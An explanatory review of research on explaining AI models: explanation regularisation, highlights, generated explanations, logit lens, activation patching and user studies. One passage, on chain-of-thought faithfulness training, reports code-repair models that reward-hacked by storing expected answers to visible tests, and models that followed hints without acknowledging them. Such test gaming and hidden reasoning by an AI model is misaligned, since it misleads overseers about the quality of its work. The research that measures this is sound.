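In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) repeated the sentiment experiment with a closely related model, the absolute-error criterion and fifteen runs per method. They measured F1 instead of accuracy. Besides attention and input-times-gradient, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers.

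| Training | SST (familiar) | Movies | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Attention rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| Attention rollout, strictly enforced | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, strictly enforced | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 |

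The gain from input-times-gradient on Movies shrank from 5.7 points to 0.1, but attention still helped a little. Much of that improvement came from having fewer bad runs, which fits the idea that the extra term steadies training.

To check whether the models had started to rely on the marked words, Ferreira and colleagues then explained each trained model with attribution methods not used in its training. Their measure of agreement with people's marks is 100 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, and 50 if the ranking is random. Training with attention raised the agreement of the attention weights from 35.6 to 78.6. But when measured with DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model, agreement went from 58.5 to 58.4. The model had rearranged the attention in its last layer, the only layer the explanation loss measured, and otherwise processed the text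 much as before.

The attention extractor gave the most consistent gains in both studies, but it seems to have barely changed how the model used words. These gains are therefore poor evidence that relying on the right words helps a model generalise.

The two rows marked "strictly enforced" come from stricter training, in which only models with an explanation loss close to the lowest achievable are kept. When it used attention rollout, this training did change the models throughout, and DecompX's agreement with people rose from 58.5 to 76.9. These models relied more on the words people marked, but they did worse on every dataset.

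For sentiment at least, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that relying on human-marked words improves generalisation. A model restricted to the marked words may lose useful context, such as the "but" in the film review. However, the marks came from a rule applied to older sentiment ratings of individual phrases, not from people marking the reasons for a label, so better marks might give a better result. The study also covered only one task and one model.

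Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested more widely, with four small models on 14 classification tasks built from six datasets. They trained the last layer's attention to match the marked words. Average performance over three runs improved on about half the tasks for each model (6 for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo). The best result on new data was BERT's on an argument-recognition task. Its F1 rose by a relative 14% on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on the new topics.

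Kamp and colleagues also tested whether sufficiency, the score from keeping only the highlighted words, predicted where such training would help. They expected the greatest benefit where the highlighted words alone were enough for a confident prediction, but they found no reliable relationship. A developer therefore can't use a good sufficiency score to decide whether highlighting words in more data would be worthwhile.

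### Would any highlights do?

If a model benefits because it learns which evidence matters, then training it with wrong highlights should remove the benefit. The best-known version of this experiment used models that answer questions about images, where a highlight marks a region of the picture. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on a dataset called VQA-CP. These are the results for one of them, HINT:

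| Regions marked as relevant in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% |
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2% |
| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 48.1% |
| None, with an extra penalty on the model's answers | 48.9% |

Pointing the model at the wrong parts of the picture worked just as well. The method in the last row used no regions and penalised the model on 1% of the training examples, whether its answers were right or wrong. VQA-CP is designed so that the common answers in the training data differ from those in the test data. A model that has learned to guess the common training answers therefore does badly, and anything that disrupts this guessing helps. On a version of the dataset without this difference, HINT reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

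This result is a serious problem for explanation regularisation because few studies include random highlights as a control. The main experiments by Joshi and colleagues don't include this control, so their gains could have the same cause. But the result doesn't show that correct highlights are always useless. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that poor data hid their benefit. It reports that, in one common training set, matching objects by their location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Many test questions also concerned things that the model's image data did not contain.

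*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) provides better evidence that correct highlights help. Its method adds several more direct objectives to the usual explanation loss. The model is trained to answer correctly when given only the relevant regions, to have low confidence when given only irrelevant ones, and to give the irrelevant regions scores near zero. On new data, the method beat both ordinary training and the previous best method by up to 4.7 points on one dataset. Random highlights did not produce the improvement, so the model must have learned something from the human ones. Early experiments suggested that training the attention weights directly didn't work.

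They then looked at individual answers, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the role of faithfulness itself. Answers were more often correct when the model's highlights agreed with people's, but only if the highlights were also faithful. This makes sense because only a faithful highlight shows which evidence the model used. But this correlation doesn't show that making explanations more faithful would make the answers more accurate.

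Ying and colleagues also asked whether a developer could predict a model's accuracy on new data from tests of whether it was "right for the right reasons", such as its accuracy when given only the relevant regions. Adding these tests to ordinary accuracy on familiar data did not improve the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues found that, for text, neither accuracy on familiar reviews nor agreement with people's marks predicted which models would do well on new reviews.

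### When accuracy and highlights part ways

Medical images offer a realistic test because images from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A model that learned to recognise the source would therefore do badly on the test data.

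The study compared several methods of making a model ignore everything outside a marked area. A second experiment, on pneumonia, used the angle of the X-ray as the misleading clue. Accuracy here means the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's highlights fit the marked area.

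| Training | Heart: accuracy | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scramble everything outside the area | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked area, much like an explanation loss. ActDiff trains the model to have similar activations whether or not that area is scrambled. Most of these methods improved accuracy on the shifted data, sometimes by a lot, but the models with better highlights were often not the more accurate ones. On pneumonia, ActDiff was the most accurate, yet its highlights overlapped least with the marked area. When the training data contained no misleading clue, the methods helped little, and some greatly reduced accuracy. ActDiff's accuracy on enlarged hearts fell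 to 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that highlights are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. Unfaithful highlights would also explain their results, since ActDiff may have led the model to use the lungs without the highlights showing it. In an artificial dataset with an obvious misleading shape in the corner, accuracy and overlap did improve together. That is closer to the case of the faulty classifier, where a developer knows which single word causes the problem. Training with highlights seems most promising in such cases, and much less so as a general method.

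### What can a highlight teach?

People's marks are also less useful to a model than they seem. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a trained model only the passages that people had marked as necessary for answering reading questions. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the marks did contain useful information. But on about a quarter of the questions, accuracy fell from 27% with the full text to zero with the marked passages alone. Leaving out marked words did much more damage than including irrelevant ones. When Carton and colleagues adapted the training to these findings, for example by ignoring unhelpful marks, accuracy improved by 3 percentage points on the reading questions but only 0.4 on e-SNLI. Both gains were on the kinds of data the model was trained on.

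A model may also already know what an explanation could teach it. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task where the explanations contained information that was hard to work out from the examples. A model that could look up past explanations scored over 95%, while models without them stayed below 65%. The same approach didn't improve results on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. The approach supplied explanations as extra text instead of using them to constrain training, so these results don't directly test explanation regularisation. But they suggest that a model won't gain much from being shown that "wonderful" is a positive word if it already learned this from millions of other texts.

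Models that read a written explanation before answering provide some support for the claim. *PINTO* (2022) describes a training penalty that makes a model's answers depend more faithfully on such explanations, and reports better accuracy on both familiar and new data. Adding the explanations without the penalty did not always help. This work is closer to the original claim than most work on highlights, because the training targets faithfulness instead of agreement with people.

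### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, May 2026) pursues the same goal in newer language models that reason before they answer. It starts from the idea that information should pass from the question to the answer only through the reasoning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a program that checks only the answers, rewards such a shortcut as much as honest reasoning. The researchers kept the responses and rewards the same and changed only the update, the step that adjusts the model, in one of four ways:

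| Method | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer has no direct access to the question, only to the reasoning |
| Gradient mask | The answer keeps its access to the question, but the update can't strengthen that direct connection |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning part of the response contributes directly to changes in the model's numbers |
| FACT | The update distorts the model's internal representation of the question, so that relying on it directly works less well |

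They judged the reasoning by three standards. It is *sufficient* if another model, given only the reasoning, is confident about the answer. (This differs from the deletion score of the same name.) It is *complete* if the question adds little about the answer that the reasoning doesn't already contain, and *necessary* if changing the reasoning would change the answer. The researchers estimated the last two with gradients:

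question share = gradients at the question / gradients at the question, reasoning and answer

reasoning share = gradients at the reasoning / gradients at the question, reasoning and answer

If the gradients add up to 3 over the question, 6 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer, the question share is 0.3 and the reasoning share is 0.6. A low question share suggests completeness, and a high reasoning share suggests necessity. To test the scores, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a DeepSeek model 54.3%, and all three scores correctly ranked Qwen higher. With only two models, however, each score had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. An alternative measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order.

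In the main test of new conditions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, using either the ordinary update or CoT Gradient. They then tested both models on 1,000 other problems with wrong hints added. CoT Gradient improved all three faithfulness scores. It had no effect on accuracy without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints "at comparable rates". When a model followed a wrong hint, the hint became steadily less visible in its reasoning over ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient it appeared in some form about 90% of the time. Faithfulness therefore carried over to a kind of hint that was absent from training.

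The code-repair experiment had a similar result. Models could earn the reward by fixing a program or by storing the expected answers to the visible tests. Under every method, they learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, they still cheated, but they more often wrote the stored answers in their reasoning, where a reviewer could find them.

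In one experiment, accuracy improved along with faithfulness. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic questions with hints that were correct three-quarters of the time. Training with CoT Gradient made the model substantially more accurate on questions with wrong hints than ordinary training did. But the training data already included wrong hints, so this is not evidence about new data. The other three methods also made the model mention the hints more often, but without a comparable gain in accuracy.

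## How are highlights and scores turned into sentences?

End users have to be able to read highlights and scores, but even specialists often misread them. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed machine learning practitioners using common interpretability tools. According to Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, they found that even experts misunderstood how to read SHAP's charts and often took them at face value. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) call it a common finding that practitioners misunderstand such tools, trust them too much and misuse them.

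A Shapley chart for the film review "The plot is dull but the ending is wonderful" would have a bar of +0.575 for "wonderful" and one of −0.275 for "dull". The +0.575 is the average amount that "wonderful" adds to the probability, which starts at 0.50 for the review without either word, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the classifier is 57.5% sure. Because Shapley values are averages, deleting "dull" would raise the probability by 0.15, not by the 0.275 that another reader might expect.

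Starting points can confuse users of other displays too. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a tool that presents each feature as evidence for or against a prediction, such as a fever that doubles the odds of flu. They interviewed ten practitioners who were using the tool. Most could answer questions with its help, but some struggled with prior probabilities, meaning how likely each answer was before any evidence. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a good tutorial.

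Highlights have no numbers to misread, but the reader has to guess which way each marked word pushed.

### Three ways to write the sentence

A sentence can do some of this interpretation for the reader. Developers have three main ways of producing one:

| Method | How it works | Possible sentence for the film review |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A programmer writes a sentence with blanks, and software fills in the words and scores | "Without 'wonderful', the probability of 'positive' would fall from 80% to 10%." |
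| Language model given the scores | A prompt lists the scores and asks for an explanation | "The label is positive mainly because of 'wonderful'. The word 'dull' counted slightly against it." |
| Generator trained with highlights | A text model learns from human-written explanations, with the highlights as extra input | "The wonderful ending makes up for the dull plot." |

Templates are predictable, and the software won't copy a number wrongly. But if the programmer has misunderstood the scores, every explanation repeats the mistake. For example, filling the blanks of the template in the table with Shapley values would produce the false sentence "Without 'dull', the probability of 'positive' would rise by 27.5 points".

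Chromik tried using templates to explain a model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a repayment. The screen showed a table of loan requests, with cells in red if they raised the predicted risk and green if they lowered it. Box plots showed how each value had affected other predictions, and template sentences appeared when the user hovered over a cell or plot. Sixteen people with graduate degrees, four of whom had practical experience of machine learning, explored the screen for 10 to 15 minutes and were then asked to predict the model's output for six loan requests.

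Six of the sixteen participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of them beat a random guess. Several participants liked the sentences, and one found the graph hard to understand without them. Another wanted a summary of each loan request. Nobody used the same screen without the sentences, so the study can't show whether the sentences helped. But Chromik cites earlier work by Gkatzia and colleagues in which combining charts with sentences improved people's decisions by 44%.

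A language model can write the kind of summary that this participant wanted, as one did for the finance specialist who used it to reword Shapley values for colleagues. But the model may add something the scores don't contain. Given +0.575 and −0.275, it might write that the classifier "considers endings more important than plots". Two numbers about one review can't support that claim, even though it sounds reasonable.

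A trained generator can produce the most natural sentences because it learns from explanations that people wrote. But those explanations justify the label and may not match how the model reached its prediction.

### Two places where the sentence can go wrong

An explanation written from scores may be wrong because the scores misrepresent the model or because the wording misstates them. The faulty classifier, which labels any review that mentions an ending as positive, can illustrate both errors.

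Suppose an attribution method wrongly gives "wonderful" the highest score, and a template produces the sentence "The most important word was 'wonderful'." The sentence reports the score correctly but describes the classifier incorrectly. Now suppose the method correctly gives "ending" the highest score, and a language model writes "The label is positive because the reviewer loved the ending." This wording is wrong, since the classifier would give the same label to a review that called the ending terrible. Software that only checks whether the sentence contains "ending" would not detect this error.

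Deletion tests compare the scores with the model, but a tester has to compare the sentence with the scores to check the wording. Word-insertion tests compare the finished sentence directly with the model, so they can catch a failure in either the scores or the wording, but the developer can't tell from the result which one to fix.

### Feeding highlights into a text generator

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built a trained generator called G-TEx. It works in four steps:

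1. Train a text model to predict labels only.
2. Find the words this model relied on. G-TEx uses attention weights from the last layer, taken from the one attention head (a unit that combines information from different words) that contributed most to the label. It keeps the top 30% of words.
3. Join the highlighted words into a graph. For the film review, a line might connect "dull" and "wonderful".
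4. Add a layer that mixes each word's activations with those of the words connected to it. Then train the whole model on human-written explanations, so that it writes a label followed by an explanation.

In one example from e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the first sentence describes a woman asleep at home and the second a woman giving a shushing sign. The human explanation is that she can't do both at once. A graph that connects "asleep" with "giving" should steer the model towards that reason, so Yuan and colleagues also tried graphs that join pairs of words or phrases from the two parts of the input.

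The published version, a chapter of Sun's thesis, tests the highlights themselves. Removing the highlighted words affected the model more than removing the same number of random words (a comprehensiveness of 3.81 against 2.56, on a different scale from the earlier examples). Sufficiency was also better, at 4.85 against 5.30, where lower is better. The highlights are therefore better than chance, at least for the one model and dataset tested, but that is a low standard. Ferreira and colleagues found that attention in a model's last layer can change greatly while the model's use of words stays much the same, so this attention is a doubtful guide to the model's reasons. The highlights also describe the model after step 1, while the label and the explanation come from the model after step 4.

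Yuan and colleagues ran the original word-insertion test on the finished explanations, with 16 insertions per example. An example counted as unfaithful if any inserted word changed the label but was missing from the new explanation. They report that G-TEx reduced the share of unfaithful examples by up to 12.18 percentage points.

That share depends on both how often insertions change the label and how often the explanation then leaves out the inserted word. Dividing one published score by another separates the two rates. The table compares ordinary training on human explanations with G-TEx using single-word highlights. In the ComVE dataset, the model has to pick the statement that contradicts common sense.

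| Model and dataset | Examples where the label changed | Of these, examples with a missing word | Unfaithful examples overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 37% → 33% | 48% → 34% | 18% → 11% |
| BART, e-SNLI | 39% → 33% | 58% → 45% | 23% → 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, e-SNLI | 32% → 33% | 45% → 31% | 14% → 10% |
| T5, ComVE | 75% → 63% | 92% → 91% | 69% → 57% |
| BART, ComVE | 77% → 66% | 91% → 88% | 71% → 58% |
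| Llama 3.2 1B, ComVE | 72% → 61% | 87% → 84% | 63% → 51% |

The headline reduction of 12.18 points comes from BART on ComVE, where the explanations barely improved. The score fell mostly because the label changed less often. If it had changed as often as before, the reduction would have been about 2.5 points. The improvement on e-SNLI is real. It is clearest for Llama, where the label changed about as often with G-TEx as without it, while the share of examples with a missing word fell from 45% to 31%. However, a generator could also improve its score on this test by mentioning more words.

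Other results were weaker. On ComVE, T5 produced unfaithful explanations more often with graphs of word pairs (77%) or phrase pairs (76%) than with ordinary training (69%). Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because every ComVE input begins with the same question, so connections between the question and the statements carry little information. On a third dataset, of commonsense questions, every explanation from every BART model failed the test.

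How the generator receives the highlights also affects faithfulness. For T5 on e-SNLI with word pairs, 11% of examples were unfaithful when the model used the graph. When the researchers instead trained it with the highlights listed as text at the end of the input, 21% were unfaithful, which is worse than the 18% with no highlights.

Three doctoral students in computer science then rated 100 explanations from each T5 model on a scale from 1 to 7. For overall quality, they gave these average scores:

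| Training | e-SNLI | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.28 | 5.53 |
| G-TEx, single words | 6.06 | 5.20 |
| G-TEx, word pairs | 6.37 | 5.61 |
| G-TEx, phrase pairs | 6.26 | 5.63 |

The best G-TEx versions gained about a tenth of a point, and the single-word version lost more than that on both datasets. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, so these differences mean very little. The raters judged whether an explanation covered the important points, fitted the label and read well, so their ratings measure plausibility and can't detect a failure in either of the two places.

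### Explaining why a fact-checking model is unsure

A confidence score of 73% from a claim-checking model doesn't help a fact-checker decide what to look up next. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) designed CLUE, a system that explains where the model's uncertainty comes from, in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. CLUE gives a language model its own highlights in a prompt, so it also shows how closely such models follow what they are given.

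The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE first measures how uncertain the model is, using the probabilities of the three verdicts:

uncertainty = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

If the model assigns its three verdicts probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.39. If two verdicts are equally likely, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, it rises to 0.95. The maximum is 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

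CLUE then looks for connected phrases in the claim and the evidence, again using attention weights from a single head in the last layer. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then gives the three highest-scoring pairs to the original model and prompts it to give a verdict and explain how these pairs affect its confidence.

Imagine splitting the film review into two pieces of evidence for the claim "The film is worth seeing":

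| Phrases | Relation |
|---|---|
| "worth seeing" (claim) and "ending is wonderful" (evidence 1) | Agree |
| "worth seeing" (claim) and "plot is dull" (evidence 2) | Disagree |
| "ending is wonderful" (evidence 1) and "plot is dull" (evidence 2) | Disagree |

The explanation might be "The praise for the ending supports the claim, but the complaint about the plot conflicts with it, which makes the verdict less certain." A second version of CLUE also steers the model while it writes, by reducing the weight of all words outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth in the 100 attention heads that most affect the model's uncertainty. Both versions work without training but need access to the model's internal calculations.

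Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 health claims from a dataset called HealthVer and 600 claims from DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. They inserted 12 random words into each case, one at a time, and calculated the correlation between how much each word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. Unlike the original word-insertion test, this can use insertions that leave the verdict unchanged. The comparison was a prompt that asked the model to find the important phrase pairs itself. These are the correlations, where 1 would be perfect:

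| Model and dataset | Model finds the pairs itself | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE scored higher every time, but a correlation of 0.10 is still very weak. Without CLUE, the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less, and adding it only brought them close to having no relationship with what mattered. Four of the six results with steering are statistically significant, though the calculation treats all 7,200 insertions as independent when they come from only 600 cases. The choice of model may matter more than the method. A reasoning model based on Qwen scored 0.12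 on HealthVer without CLUE, and 0.18 with steering.

These correlations compare the finished explanation with the model, so they can't show where the faithfulness went missing. Two other measures look directly at the wording. One is the share of the supplied phrase pairs that the explanation mentioned. The other is the share of the pairs it mentioned that were not among those supplied. These are the results with steering, which were mostly better than those without it:

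| Model | Supplied pairs mentioned: HealthVer | Supplied pairs mentioned: DRUID | Mentioned pairs not supplied: HealthVer | Mentioned pairs not supplied: DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44% | 28% | 53% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 23% | 15% | 77% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 30% | 50% | 47% |

The prompt listed three pairs for the models to discuss, but they left out more than half of them. In most cases, at least half of the pairs they did discuss were not on the list. Newer and larger models would probably follow the instruction better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a language model will report the scores it receives just because the prompt tells it to.

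The phrase pairs also had problems. The researchers inspected 150 of them and found that 35 contained a fragment, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or a phrase too vague to mean much, such as "is not". GPT-4o gave the wrong relation to 21 pairs, and 13 of these mistakes ended up in the explanations. A user would then read that two pieces of evidence were unrelated when they agreed. The inspection checked whether the pairs made sense and had the right labels, but not whether they made the model uncertain. There is reason to doubt that they did, because another chapter of Sun's thesis found that attention-based highlights were of little use for showing which part of a supplied text a model had used.

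Finally, twelve people recruited online ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked CLUE first 67 to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the ordinary prompt 24 to 34% of the time. However, these figures appear to combine the two versions of CLUE. Because CLUE supplied two of the three explanations, it would have come first about 67% of the time if people had chosen at random, and its share for overall quality was 68%.

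The average ranks are more informative. A rank of 1 is best, and ties were possible:

| Criterion | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage of important points | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

People may have found CLUE slightly more helpful and complete, but they had almost no overall preference. They also rarely agreed with one another. Their agreement on overall quality ranged from 0.002 to 0.158 across four groups of claims, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off, because steering gave more faithful explanations while the version without it ranked higher for quality. But the average ranks differed by only 0.02, which is far too little to establish a trade-off.

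As with G-TEx, the rankings did not measure whether the scores or the wording accurately reflected the model. Nobody had to use an explanation to decide whether a verdict was right, though a later user study in Sun's thesis asked people to do this.

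## Can lay users work with explanations of a model's internals?

Highlights, and the sentences built from them, describe the input, which a user can at least read. Explanations of a model's internals describe its activations, which are lists of numbers. Some tools let people experiment with these numbers, while others turn them into sentences or charts.

### Reading a layer as words

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The activations pass through many layers, and after the last one the model converts them into a probability for every token that could come next. Logit lens applies this final conversion to the activations at an earlier layer, producing a ranked list of tokens that shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

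*PatchLens* demonstrates the technique on Llama 3.1 70B with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris". At layer 20, "France" is first and "Paris" is third in the list for the word "Tower". The model therefore already has information about the tower's location at that position, where it can use only the words "The Eiffel Tower".

The list of words that logit lens produces is an approximation, and early layers often give words that seem unrelated to the prompt. A later layer may change the top word, and information the model relies on may not appear near the top. For example, the sentiment that Tigges and colleagues found at commas wouldn't necessarily show up as a word like "positive". Logit lens also can't show whether the model uses the information that the list reveals.

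### Moving a state from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses that information. It copies the activations at one position and layer from one run of the model into another run, then checks whether the output changes. It is like a deletion test, except that the tester changes the model's internal state instead of the input. The Eiffel Tower example takes three runs:

| Prompt | Change | Next word |
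|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | None | Paris |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | None | Rome |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | At layer 20, the activations at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", are those from "Tower" | Paris |

The copied activations were enough to change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris" for this pair of prompts. This doesn't show that the model stores the location only there, or that the same layer matters for other landmarks. Researchers test for both by repeating the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

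If the answer had stayed "Rome", the information might have been somewhere else, or the prompts might have been badly matched. A researcher would try another position, but a beginner could easily conclude that the tool was broken.

### What philosophy students found difficult

Before building the PatchLens tool, its developers ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a logit lens tutorial in a programming notebook, then investigated a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

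The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". One prompt can't establish that a model has learned a stereotype, and the students found it much harder to design a series of comparable prompts than to write one. They were also confused to learn that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Some finished the workshop less confident that they understood language models, which may have been a healthy correction because they had been the most confident beforehand.

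The developers responded to these problems in the design of PatchLens, which runs in a web browser:

| Problem in the workshop | Solution in PatchLens |
|---|---|
| Students had to write code | Users click a cell to read it and drag it onto another prompt to patch it |
| Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display logit lens results | Each cell in a grid shows the word that ranks first at that position and layer |
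| Logit lens couldn't show what the model used | Users can run both techniques |
| Students struggled to design experiments | Guided activities supply prompts that the developers have already tested |
| Students couldn't judge what a result proved | Notes next to each view explain what it can't show |
| The model didn't behave like a chatbot | Opening screens explain the difference |

Ten other philosophy students tried the first complete version. Nine of them rated it on a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Participants couldn't find their way around without help, so the developers added a walkthrough. Two participants found the screen crowded, but the developers kept the dense grid because it shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer.

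### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is a popular teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the user's browser. It animates how text moves through the model, and users can enter their own text or change how randomly the model picks the next word. It teaches how such a model makes predictions in general, while PatchLens lets users investigate how a model arrived at a particular prediction.

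*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared its tool with a blog post and a video among 90 people who knew little about generative AI. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of quiz questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. People who watched the video rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, despite their lower scores. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some for failing simple questions about the material they had studied. This would make the comparison unfair if one group lost more of its weaker learners than the others.

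In the *PatchLens* study, the researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal AI background to one of the two tools:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
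| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The data are therefore consistent with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or a very small advantage for PatchLens. The study was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of 2.20 questions or more.

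This result makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but it doesn't show that the tools teach equally well. It also can't show whether PatchLens users learned anything, because nobody took the test beforehand and every group had a tool. Transformer Explainer's users happened to be more interested in AI from the start, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

All 13 questions were about language models in general. None required participants to interpret a logit lens list or the result of a patch, so the study didn't test the skills specific to PatchLens. One question was about what a model's explanation of its own answer is, and the correct choice was newly generated text, not a record of the model's internal steps. That question belonged to one of the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest. On all three, they rated themselves high compared with their scores,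 so seeing inside a model apparently didn't keep them from overestimating what they knew.

PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one and mostly added words to the sentence already on the screen. Many of the PatchLens prompts copied the form of a tutorial example with new content. After an example about a favourite colour, one person claimed to have told the model their favourite kind of pet earlier and left it to name the animal, which tested whether the model knew anything beyond the prompt. Some of the difference comes from the tools' designs, since PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt and its activities suggest that users try their own. Writing a prompt also shows only that a user was engaged, and they may not have understood the result.

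Mental demand was lower with PatchLens by a statistically significant margin, but the median was still high, at 7 out of 10. PatchLens users complained more about the controls than about the ideas. One spent a long time on patching and said, "I don't think I got it to work". Problems with the controls are probably easier to fix than the difficulty of the subject, but users who can't tell whether an experiment worked can't learn much from its result.

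### A narrator for complicated charts

ELIA is a web application that explains experiments to users instead of asking them to run their own. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe how it analyses OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, in three ways. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they give these results:

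| Analysis | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Input words that influenced the output | "France" mattered most |
| Function vectors | Tasks whose average activations resemble those of the prompt | The prompt resembles questions about capitals |
| Circuit tracing | Internal features active at each layer, and the connections between them | Features for grammar and countries lead to features for geographical knowledge |

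Each analysis produces a chart. ELIA sends the chart and a short summary of its data to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, meaning one that can read images as well as text. This model writes a narrative for the user, which ELIA checks in three steps:

1. The same vision-language model lists the factual claims in its narrative.
2. A program compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart.
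3. For more general claims, the vision-language model judges whether they are plausible given the data.

The user sees whether each claim passed. Adding up the published counts gives these results:

| Analysis | Claims verified | Range across types of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 181 of 204 (89%) | 87–92% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 (97%) | 92–100% |
| Circuit tracing | 297 of 308 (96%) | 96–98% |

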